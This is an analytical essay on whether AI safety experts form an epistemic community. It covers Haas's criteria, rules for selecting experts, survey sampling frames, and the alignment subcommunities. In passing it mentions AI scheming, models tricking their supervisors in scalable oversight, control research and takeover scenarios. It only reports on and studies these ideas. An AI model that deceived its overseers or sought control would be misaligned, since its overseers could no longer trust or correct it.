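# Who counts as an AI safety expert: the field's subcommunities and its boundary

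## What an epistemic community is, and why its membership matters

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and want governments to act on them. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states sometimes cooperate on matters that few politicians understand, such as atmospheric chemistry or nuclear strategy. Many people advise governments as experts on AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Whether they form an epistemic community depends on which of them are included, and nobody has settled that.

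*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) traces the term "epistemic community" to the sociologist Burkart Holzner, who first used it in 1968. The political scientist Ernst Haas brought it into the study of international relations. Most scholars still work from the version developed by his son, Peter Haas, who edited a special issue of the journal *International Organization* on the subject in 1992.

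### Haas's definition and the ozone experts

Haas (1992), in the issue's *Introduction*, defines an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can make an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in that domain. They may come from several disciplines. Four shared beliefs or aims hold them together, and the experts behind the treaty that protects the ozone layer illustrate each one.

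Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam packaging. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from these gases destroys ozone high in the atmosphere, where the ozone layer screens out ultraviolet light. A British team reported large ozone losses over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and in 1990 ninety-three countries agreed to ban the chemicals that destroy ozone. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), a companion article by Haas, describes the experts' role in these events and draws on more than thirty-five interviews.

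*Principled beliefs* are the shared values that give members a reason to act. The political scientist Claire Dunlop points out in *Epistemic Communities: A Reply to Toke* (2000) that the ozone experts urged governments to restrict CFCs before anyone had confirmed the Rowland-Molina hypothesis, because the damage done while the United States waited for proof might be irreversible. Chemistry could not settle whether to act without proof, because someone who accepted all the science could still have preferred to wait.

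*Causal beliefs* are shared views about what produces the problem and which policies would change it. Here the members traced ozone loss to chlorine from CFCs, and models linked emissions, which governments could control, to public health, which they cared about. The projected health effects were 90 percent greater if emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent.

Haas uses *notions of validity* to mean the standards that members set among themselves for weighing evidence and settling disputes. These standards mattered a good deal for ozone because at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes take place in the stratosphere, and most models left out a number of them. People who agreed about chlorine could still have argued endlessly over whose projections to trust. One way they dealt with this was a 1987 scientific meeting under the United Nations Environment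 Programme, which compared the different models' projections for various control strategies.

The last of the four is a *common policy enterprise*, a set of practices and problems to which members apply their professional skill, presumably because they think people will be better off for it. The ozone experts gathered information, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. The Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told the US Senate in October 1987 that industry needed to make further cuts at once.

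Recognised competence differs from the other requirements because it depends on people outside the group. A circle of friends could share values, theories, standards of evidence and a political programme and still be ignored. People listen to Haas's experts because of their training, prestige and reputation in a field that society or its leaders value. The field need not be a natural science. Cross argues that diplomats, judges, bankers and senior military officers have as good a claim to authoritative knowledge as scientists do.

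### How experts are supposed to move governments

Haas starts from the idea that governments often do not know what they want. Officials cannot work out on their own how a gas released today will affect the stratosphere over a century, and their success may depend on what other states decide. Faced with this uncertainty, they look for people who can explain the process and the probable results of each course of action. A crisis often prompts the search because it disrupts established routines and leaves politicians unsure even which policy would help their own careers. Sometimes the experts cause the shock themselves by publishing a discovery that reaches the newspapers.

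Advice of this kind can change what a government sees as its interests. Experts who explain the causes of a problem may show officials that they stand to lose from something they had ignored, or that a remedy in one area will do harm in another. Experts can also rule out some policies as unworkable, leaving politicians to choose from the rest.

For their influence to last, members need access to policymakers, and preferably official posts. Haas describes communities whose members take positions in advisory and regulatory bodies and continue to shape policy after the first alarm has passed. Scientists in different countries also read the same journals, attend the same conferences and do joint research, so they may give their governments much the same account of a problem. A government that accepts this account can lead others to do the same. In Haas's ozone study, the experts' influence on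 the United States and on DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was decisive because it changed the conditions under which every other government and firm had to decide.

Scholars disagree about how often this happens. Haas concedes that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can do. In the same special issue, John Ikenberry examined the British and American economists who helped plan the postwar economy, and Haas concludes from that study that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict. Cross reports a more skeptical view from Ronald Krebs, who thinks leaders consult experts about technical details but seldom about the basic questions of foreign policy. James Sebenius objected that experts have to bargain for allies like everyone else. Cross instead widens the role of experts, arguing that uncertainty is the normal state of international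 politics, so expert networks are active between crises as well as after them.

The mechanism does not require the experts to be right. Haas says the approach concerns their political influence and leaves aside whether their advice is correct.

### Interest groups, professions and disciplines

Haas separates epistemic communities from their neighbours mainly by asking which beliefs the members share.

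| | Members share causal beliefs | Members do not share causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Members share principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **Members do not share principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

Haas argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. M. J. Peterson's study of whaling, also in the 1992 issue, classes the cetologists, who studied whales, as the epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry as an economic interest group, and the environmentalists as a coalition lobbying for a cause.

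Withdrawing from a debate after years of trying to win it is hard, and it is unclear how many experts would do it. Their politics seem to influence their advice. Dunlop's handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities* (2011) cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union whose policy preferences varied with their country and their position on the left-right spectrum.

A discipline is a field of study, while a profession is an occupation with its own training, barriers to entry and code of conduct. People in either may share methods and a body of accepted knowledge without agreeing on how people should use it. Haas gives the example of economists, who as a whole form a profession. The Keynesians among them, who hold particular views about the economy and work on projects that follow from those views, might form an epistemic community. Cross concludes that no epistemic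 community can be a whole profession, and that one profession may contain several epistemic communities with different goals.

### Two objections to the criteria

Dunlop complains that the criteria are hard to apply. In a reply that otherwise defends Haas against Toke's criticism, Dunlop notes that researchers have trouble identifying a community's members, let alone getting access to them, and that this may have put some scholars off using the framework. Later use of the framework supports this. For the handbook chapter, Dunlop found 638 works in 54 disciplines that cited Haas's introduction, but few had identified a community by its four shared beliefs. Most used the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give policy advice.

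Dunlop also objects that Haas never ranks the four. Causal beliefs and notions of validity seem to come first, since Haas uses them to tell experts from lobbyists, but Haas does not say what that implies for the other two or allow for cases where one of those dominates. The table above partly answers this by classing a group without common values as a discipline, and one without common causal beliefs as an interest group or a movement. It does not cover partial agreement, which is what a researcher will usually find. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, concluded that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground against their rivals. Adler still counted them as one epistemic community, though someone stricter might have counted three or four, or none.

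Cross would stop asking for a yes or a no. Epistemic communities "do not simply exist or not exist" in this account; they are stronger or weaker, and much of their strength comes from internal cohesion. Cross proposes to gauge cohesion by four things:

- how competitively the group selects its members and how thoroughly it trains them;
- how often they meet, and how well they get to know one another when they do;
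- whether they share professional norms, such as a procedure for reaching consensus;
- whether they have a common culture, meaning a sense of purpose and identity.

Each ranges from weak to strong, and a group need not be strong on all of them. Cross illustrates the effect of common culture with senior military officers in the European Union. When their governments send firm instructions that conflict with an existing consensus, the officers often skip the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

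This deals with the factions problem, since a loose alliance can now count as a weak community. Cross only hypothesizes, though, that cohesive communities have more influence. People who trained together and meet constantly will also score highly on the measures of cohesion whether their shared view came from the evidence or from spending time together. And the score depends heavily on whom the researcher includes, because almost any network looks more cohesive when the people at its edge are left out.

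### The choice of members

An analyst can apply Haas's or Cross's criteria only to a group that somebody has already picked out, and whoever picks the group can largely determine the result.

Haas has the researcher identify a community's members first, and only then establish their beliefs, trace their activities and look for their influence. To find the members, he suggests looking among respected experts whose names recur on delegation lists for intergovernmental meetings, or who draft background papers and brief diplomats. Anyone found this way already has access to governments. He also suggests separating members from non-members by whether the main variables and equations in their models agree, so agreement among the members is a result of how they were chosen.

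This did little harm for Haas's purposes, because he was asking whether a group of like-minded experts had changed policy, and a researcher can define such a group in any way before checking what it did. It becomes a problem when the question is whether a field has an epistemic community at all.

Whether the ozone case fits the four criteria depends on who is counted as a member. They fit well if the community is only the people who pressed for controls on CFCs. Among all scientists with a view on the matter in 1978, the only consensus was that CFCs were "a potentially serious, but as yet unconfirmed, danger", a phrase Maureen Christie quotes at the start of an account of how scientific opinion on ozone shifted more than once. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of Haas's community, lists chemists and physicists from Harvard, NASA and the Max Planck Institute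 together with John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the US State Department. Including these two officials gave the community access to government by definition. A rule against industry employees would have excluded the corporate atmospheric scientists who, Haas reports, held to their findings against their company's immediate economic interest.

Machoň (2023), in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*, a study of the United Nations talks on space debris, started with professional organisations as candidate epistemic communities and tested them with measures adapted from Cross. Dunlop's handbook chapter describes government decision-makers selecting a community's members to justify a policy they had already chosen. Scientists also argue over who belongs inside their science, which sociologists call boundary-work. An issue may also have more than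 one epistemic community. In South Africa, Dunlop writes, one network of AIDS experts faced a "counter-epistemic community" with a fundamentally different understanding of the disease and radically different policies.

Researchers who study AI have to make the same choice. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expected machine learning researchers to play a key role in governing AI, and compared them with the experts who had helped to manage nuclear weapons and CFCs. Their 2019 survey went to people with papers accepted at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it. Having an accepted paper was the survey's inclusion rule, its test of who counts as an expert. Under this rule, an image recognition specialist who has never thought about safety counts as an expert, but a lawyer who works mainly on safety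 does not.

At least eight groups have some claim to count as AI safety experts, and they overlap:

- Alignment researchers do technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend.
- Staff at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models, study the risks of those models from the inside.
- Eminent deep learning scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio above all, helped to develop the methods behind today's systems and later warned the public about them.
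- Governance scholars work in law, politics, economics or policy and study how governments and companies control AI, or how they should.
- Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, some of them in organisations independent of the developers and some in government bodies known as AI safety institutes.
- Domain specialists come from older fields, such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear security, and judge what AI could do in theirs.
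- AI ethics and fairness researchers study bias, accountability, transparency and the social harms of systems already in use.
- Chinese and other non-Western researchers work on many of the same problems, often in other languages and under governments with other priorities.

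## Rules for deciding who is an AI safety expert

Nobody licenses AI safety experts, so anyone counting or surveying them has to choose a test. The usual tests are based on what people research, what they have published, where they work, how long they have trained, what their peers think of them, or how well they have predicted AI progress. Another test is whether a government has appointed them to an official panel. Each test picks out different people, so the choice affects how big the field looks and what its members appear to believe.

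### Research topic

The obvious rule is to count anyone who does research on AI safety, but researchers define AI safety in several ways. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The field then includes both people who study racial bias in face recognition and people who study whether a future AI system might seize power.

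Many people in the field would probably accept this definition. The two philosophers argue that these people often don't act on it, and describe two habits that conflict with it.

One rule is to count only people who work on catastrophes that future systems could cause. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, say they set it up mainly because powerful AI with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk our civilisation has faced. An influential research agenda from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined the field more broadly, but still "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". This rule puts people who work on bias, privacy or misinformation at the edge of the field or outside it.

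The other habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which looks for hazards in engineered systems and tries to reduce them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept borrowing its methods but object to making them a condition of membership in the field, because that would exclude both philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents tend to seek power and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them.

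The boundary of a discipline affects who works together, what gets funded, and which researchers politicians and the public treat as experts. If "AI safety" means preventing catastrophe, a legislature holding a hearing on AI safety has no reason to invite a specialist in discriminatory hiring software, however much that person knows about reducing harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a good definition should explain what the field's accepted research has in common, and should help to reduce harm. On the first point they note that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and that much of it applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that both were in its training text. On the second, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions.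 The two with narrower definitions pass over some useful projects and experts automatically, while the third judges everything by how much harm it is likely to prevent. Readers who worry most about catastrophe need not object, on this view, because if work on catastrophes really does prevent the most harm it will still come first. (The two philosophers suspect that it won't.)

The first argument is better. The second assumes that a community with a wide definition would rank projects by merit, and a definition cannot make funders do that. The word "aims" in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's rule is also a problem. They complain that two papers could report similar experiments and only the one that mentions future systems would count as safety research. But their own rule has the same weakness, because two teams could develop the same method for making a model more reliable, one to prevent harm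 and the other to sell a better product, and only the first would be doing AI safety.

Even this definition excludes some political theorists and lawyers who would appear on most lists of AI governance scholars. They study whether AI gives some people illegitimate power, or what justice requires for those it has already harmed, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that such work is often not about reducing harm.

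### Publications and employers

A publication rule is easier to apply, because conference proceedings are public. It includes anyone with an accepted paper, even a student who helped with one experiment. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for those about safety or ethics, and counted 9,634 authors whose papers in the filtered set were all about safety. That count would include a computer vision researcher with thirty papers on vision and one on safety. It falls to 1,233 when limited to authors with at least two papers in the filtered set.

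Somebody still has to decide which papers are about safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) based a narrow definition on the frameworks in which AI companies list the dangers they watch for, and put general work on reliability and explanation in a separate category. Roytburg and Miller had counted such work as safety.

Under the narrow definition, 2,182 of 69,290 papers were safety papers, and only 28 of those were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. This is surprising because the companies' frameworks are largely about such dangers. One reason may be that each paper received a single main label, so a paper on deception could have been labeled as interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A more important reason is probably that much of this work appears in company reports, preprints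 and blog posts, which a count of conference papers misses. A publication rule can therefore leave out many people who work on the field's best-known worries.

Counting by employer gives a much smaller field. A count across 70 technical organisations and 45 others found about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 of them in technical work. The equivalent total for 2022 was about 400. This method includes policy staff, model testers and campaigners who may never submit a paper to a conference, but it misses professors who work on safety in ordinary computer science departments. The 2025 list also had few Chinese groups, and it included governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. The figures for each organisation are partly guesses, since many employ people who work on other things.

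A rule that identifies experts by their employer is based on what people are paid to do, which is only loosely related to what they know. Under this rule, someone can gain or lose expert status by taking or leaving a job, even if their knowledge stays the same.

The largest of these author counts is about sixteen times the number of technical workers, partly because it includes everyone who published over six years, while the worker count covers full-time jobs in a single year. The totals of 1,233 repeat authors and 1,100 employees are similar, but this doesn't show that the two methods agree, because the author count includes no campaigners and the employee count leaves out most universities.

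### Training, and the ability to hold a conversation

Years of training are another common test. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) invited people with at least one year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role, or at least one peer-reviewed paper. This excludes people who have only read about AI, but also self-taught researchers whose work has appeared only on blogs and forums.

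The larger problem is that this training is in machine learning, which may not make anyone an expert on safety. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who observes that AI researchers usually specialise in one branch of the subject and that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked how far the right to take part in technical decisions should extend beyond certified scientists, and answered that it should depend on what people can do. They distinguished *contributory expertise*, the ability to advance the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss that work competently with those who do it without being able to advance it. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time talking to specialists. Reading is not enough,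 partly because the literature seldom shows which published results the specialists have stopped taking seriously.

Collins, a sociologist who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, tested the idea personally. Collins and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins's.

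Certificates are a poor guide to either kind of expertise. Fallout from Chernobyl contaminated sheep pastures in Cumbria, in northern England. The farmers knew the land and how their flocks grazed, but government scientists paid them little attention. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts, although they had no scientific qualifications and could not easily talk to the scientists in scientific terms.

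Applied to AI safety, the distinction allows for a lawyer or civil servant who can follow a dispute among alignment researchers and ask good questions about it, but could not run the experiments. It also explains how a distinguished machine learning scientist can lack the knowledge to take part in the same conversation. However, it does not determine which field matters. If the question is how governments should control a dangerous technology, the lawyer is the one who can contribute, and the alignment researcher may only be able to discuss the subject.

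Field's survey included a rough test of whether AI experts knew the terms used in alignment research. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Sixty-three percent of all respondents, and 70 percent of the academics among them, had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The safety researchers knew such terms better but were slightly less familiar with the machine learning concepts on the list.

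Collins and Evans would want much more than a vocabulary test, since anyone can learn four terms in an afternoon. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the alignment literature. But the skepticism could easily come first, because people who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it. The correlation was also fairly weak, at −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks.

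### Nomination and forecasting record

Another way to find experts is to ask known ones to name others. Peers can recognise good work that was never published as a paper, and they can tell when someone's reputation rests only on good publicity. The results depend heavily on who is asked first. Nominations that start with alignment researchers tend to lead to their colleagues and former students, and may never reach a specialist in algorithmic fairness or a researcher in Beijing.

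Delphi panels have a similar problem. Organisers collect anonymous answers from a group of experts, show them the group's responses and ask again, usually for several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of thirteen studies that used the method on the future of AI. Anonymity makes it harder for famous members to dominate, but it doesn't correct for whom the organisers left out. If the panel's answers converge, the wider field may not share the resulting consensus.

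A forecasting record seems more objective, since predictions can be checked against what happens. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey about what would follow if AI matched top human researchers at developing AI. They asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events in many areas. Judging expertise by forecasting record admits people who have never worked on AI and excludes most safety researchers, because they have not made enough public predictions to be scored.

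Forecasting scores can also be hard to interpret. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in its previous annual exercise was about right on AI benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. It isn't clear which of these should count towards expertise in safety. Most questions that resolve within a year are unlike the ones that worry safety researchers, and nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right about it. Someone could also predict a disaster accurately without knowing how to prevent it.

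### How the rule changes measured opinion

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people on the list had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Field added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from Cambridge's ERA fellowship, which also funded the survey. Academics made up 66 percent of respondents, industry professionals 16 percent and safety researchers 9 percent.

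They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The averages for six of the statements were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
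| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Every average in the safety column is a multiple of 1/7, so the column probably describes only seven respondents, most of them from one fellowship. The gaps in the first two rows are too wide to have come from one or two unusual answers, but seven people cannot tell us much about a whole field.

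They can show how much a survey's result depends on its mixture of respondents. Across the entire sample, the average for the first statement was 3.13, slightly toward agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks. A sample of half safety researchers and half academics with the same views would have averaged 2.42, toward disagreeing. In the last row, the groups hardly differ, so no mixture would change the result much.

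Researchers running larger surveys face the same choice when they draw up a sampling frame, the list of people from which respondents come. Three well-known surveys use quite different lists.

For its 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading machine learning venues, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92 percent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 people replied, about 15 percent of those contacted. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people who already worried about the risks. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the safety community's share of respondents.

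For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Some of these conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so the list included people who would not publish at a machine learning conference. Pew surveyed only experts living in the United States, and 1,013 took part.

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its experts by type and surveys the same panel repeatedly. The panel has more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers questions asked in April and May 2026, describes the members as leading AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and high-performing forecasters.

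| Survey | How someone gets in | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Publishing at one of six machine learning venues | Governance scholars, and safety researchers who publish elsewhere |
| Pew | Writing for or presenting at one of 21 AI conferences, and living in the United States | Everyone abroad, and staff who do not attend conferences |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Selection by the organisers as a leading figure or strong forecaster | Junior researchers, and anyone the organisers overlook |

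None of the three is a survey of AI safety experts, though people often quote such results as what "the experts" think about AI risk. An economist on the third panel would need a machine learning paper to qualify for the first list, while a doctoral student with one such paper would qualify for the first list but probably not for the third panel.

When AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023, it got similar answers about the risk of human extinction. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median estimate as the full sample. So which machine learning authors a survey includes may not matter very much, but Field's results suggest that surveying safety specialists instead matters a lot.

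The results from a hand-picked panel depend more on who is chosen. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in the institute's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. With that much disagreement, a different few hundred people could give a noticeably different median, especially if the organisers chose more of them from one of the groups.

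## Alignment researchers inside and outside the AI companies

When people speak of AI safety researchers, they usually mean alignment researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* begins the field's history with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded an alignment research centre at Berkeley. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says most academics thought the field very fringe until quite recently.

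Two movements helped popularise the subject. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists use the forum LessWrong to discuss how to think more clearly. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes both cultures as rewarding the lone researcher with an original idea more than the person who builds an organisation.

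Alignment researchers now work on several kinds of problem:

- *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal parts, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a program without its source code.
- *Black-box evaluations* test a model from the outside, by watching how it behaves.
- *Scalable oversight* means supervising systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Many proposals use one AI to supervise another, which fails if the second can trick the first.
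- *Control* research assumes that a model may have bad goals, and looks for safeguards that would catch or stop it anyway.

Alignment researchers publish preprints, company reports, and posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. The Forum's moderators say a job in alignment is not enough.

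### The argument for a single community

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in *First Monday* in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues set out to show that these people form one epistemic community. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the idea came in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had noticed a tightly clustered group outside the mainstream, and she wanted to know how the money would affect its influence.

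The study describes a community and does not measure its members' opinions. Ahmed and colleagues first trace the origins of three ideas: effective altruism, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) and AI safety itself. They then examine four "sites" where people attracted to these ideas recruit others and produce knowledge:

1. Online community-building consists of career advice and web forums, through which newcomers learn what members consider important and how to find work on it.
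2. Forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive and what it will do.
3. Research papers set out the technical problems and proposed solutions.
4. Prize competitions offer money for work on questions that the sponsors have chosen.

To show how these fit together, they imagine a computer science undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in the evenings reads papers on the same forums about making such models safer. By then the community has influenced the student's main decisions about work and life, and supplies much of the student's reading.

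Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping communities have merged into one, which lasts because its social life and research support each other. They add, in the summary of a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that members work throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching the wider debate about AI.

Their framework, epistemic culture, has a similar name to Haas's but a different purpose. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed it to describe how particular sciences make knowledge, comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists. Two physicists can belong to the same culture, using the same detectors and statistics, and still disagree about whether a particle exists.

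Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This roughly covers two of Haas's criteria, principled beliefs and notions of validity, but omits causal beliefs and a common policy enterprise. A group could therefore meet the definition even if its members blamed different causes and lobbied for opposite laws. The choice of sites also favours a finding of unity, because most of the sites offer little chance of observing an academic who works on the same technical problems but never reads the forums or enters the competitions.

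The editors of the special issue told Hendrix that its contributors reviewed one another's papers, after reviewers elsewhere had objected to criticism of the computing community. This may have allowed good work to be published, but it also means that sympathetic reviewers judged a critique of an insular community.

### What seventeen insiders disagreed about

Interviews from about the same time show less agreement. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent this, and what mistakes the field had made. Many gave the answers an outsider would expect, but McLean found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and more division on important questions than an outsider might infer.

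| View | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| An AI with the wrong goals could seize power | 7 | 2 |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent disaster | 7 | 2 |
| Mechanistic interpretability is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| People should campaign for a pause in AI development | 1 | 3 |

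The rows do not add up to 17 because McLean counted only people who raised the point.

Some of these disagreements are about what causes the danger, and they lead people to favor opposite policies. Alex Turner rejected the usual takeover story because language models already understand ordinary requests without anyone spelling out every detail. Turner thought that if an AI did take over, it would be because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 percent and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5 percent. Belrose therefore wanted developers to release powerful models openly, so that elites would not control them all. Another interviewee saw the misuse of open models as the greater existential threat.

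The interviewees also disagreed about evidence. Nine complained that the field had relied too heavily on long, abstract arguments, particularly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists, saying they had no capable models to experiment on, though he agreed that the best work had since become empirical. Interviewees also differed on which experiments would show that a model is safe. Hubinger argued that only interpretability could robustly rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra thought black-box tests might provide up to 85 percent of what was needed, and doubted there was time to wait for breakthroughs in interpretability.

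McLean's interviews with 17 people can show that a division exists but not how common it is, because of how he chose them. He looked for diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate the disagreement. But everyone he interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample probably missed disagreement at both ends.

Ahmed and McLean could both be right, since people can read the same forums and attend the same parties while disagreeing about what to do. Eight of the interviewees themselves called the field too insular, and four thought too many of its members deferred to a few leaders. In *aog's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer aog identifies two especially influential clusters. One, around MIRI, LessWrong and campaign groups such as PauseAI, thinks catastrophe is likely and wants to pause or stop AI development. The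 other, around METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic, works on practical safety techniques. Both worry about AI's dangers, but Anthropic also builds the kind of AI that people in the first cluster want to stop.

### Why so much of the work left the universities

Cost is one reason researchers work at AI companies rather than universities. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and computer science departments cannot afford that. Many researchers also believe they need a company job to work on the best models.

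Another reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Someone who expects machines to match human abilities within two years may not want to spend months writing. Researchers who leave the conferences also don't feel they are giving up a good system, since reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing.

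Krueger has collected less flattering explanations from people outside academia. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

Critics think this has lowered the quality of the field's research. Specialists in natural language processing, an older branch of AI, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers wanted to see language and read too much into what the animals did. These critics fear the same mistake in research on scheming, because most of the papers come from a small, overlapping group of people who already expect dangerous AI soon.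 They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

Speed is a good argument for preprints, but a poor one for talking mainly to friends, because a stranger can read a preprint just as quickly. Krueger's first explanation is therefore the most worrying. If everyone a researcher wants to talk to is already a colleague, faster journals would not help. The distance may be shrinking anyway. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become an extremely popular subject among students. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds a good deal of AI safety research.)

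### What company staff can see and say

Some staff at frontier AI companies can study models before release, as well as training runs and internal data that outsiders never see. Other employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

As companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind turned their research into products from about 2022, they tightened control over what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. The process also affected which projects people chose, since few wanted to spend months on work they might not be able to publish.

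Three of McLean's interviewees thought the field was too close to the companies. Researchers who work there may want their own company to reach human-level AI first, and their contracts limit what they can say about the company, in some cases for life. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although each was founded partly out of concern about safety. Daniel Filan compared the situation to people worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies.

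An employee's silence is therefore hard to interpret. The employee may have seen nothing alarming, or may have seen something alarming and been advised by a lawyer not to mention it.

### The resignation and the calls to slow down

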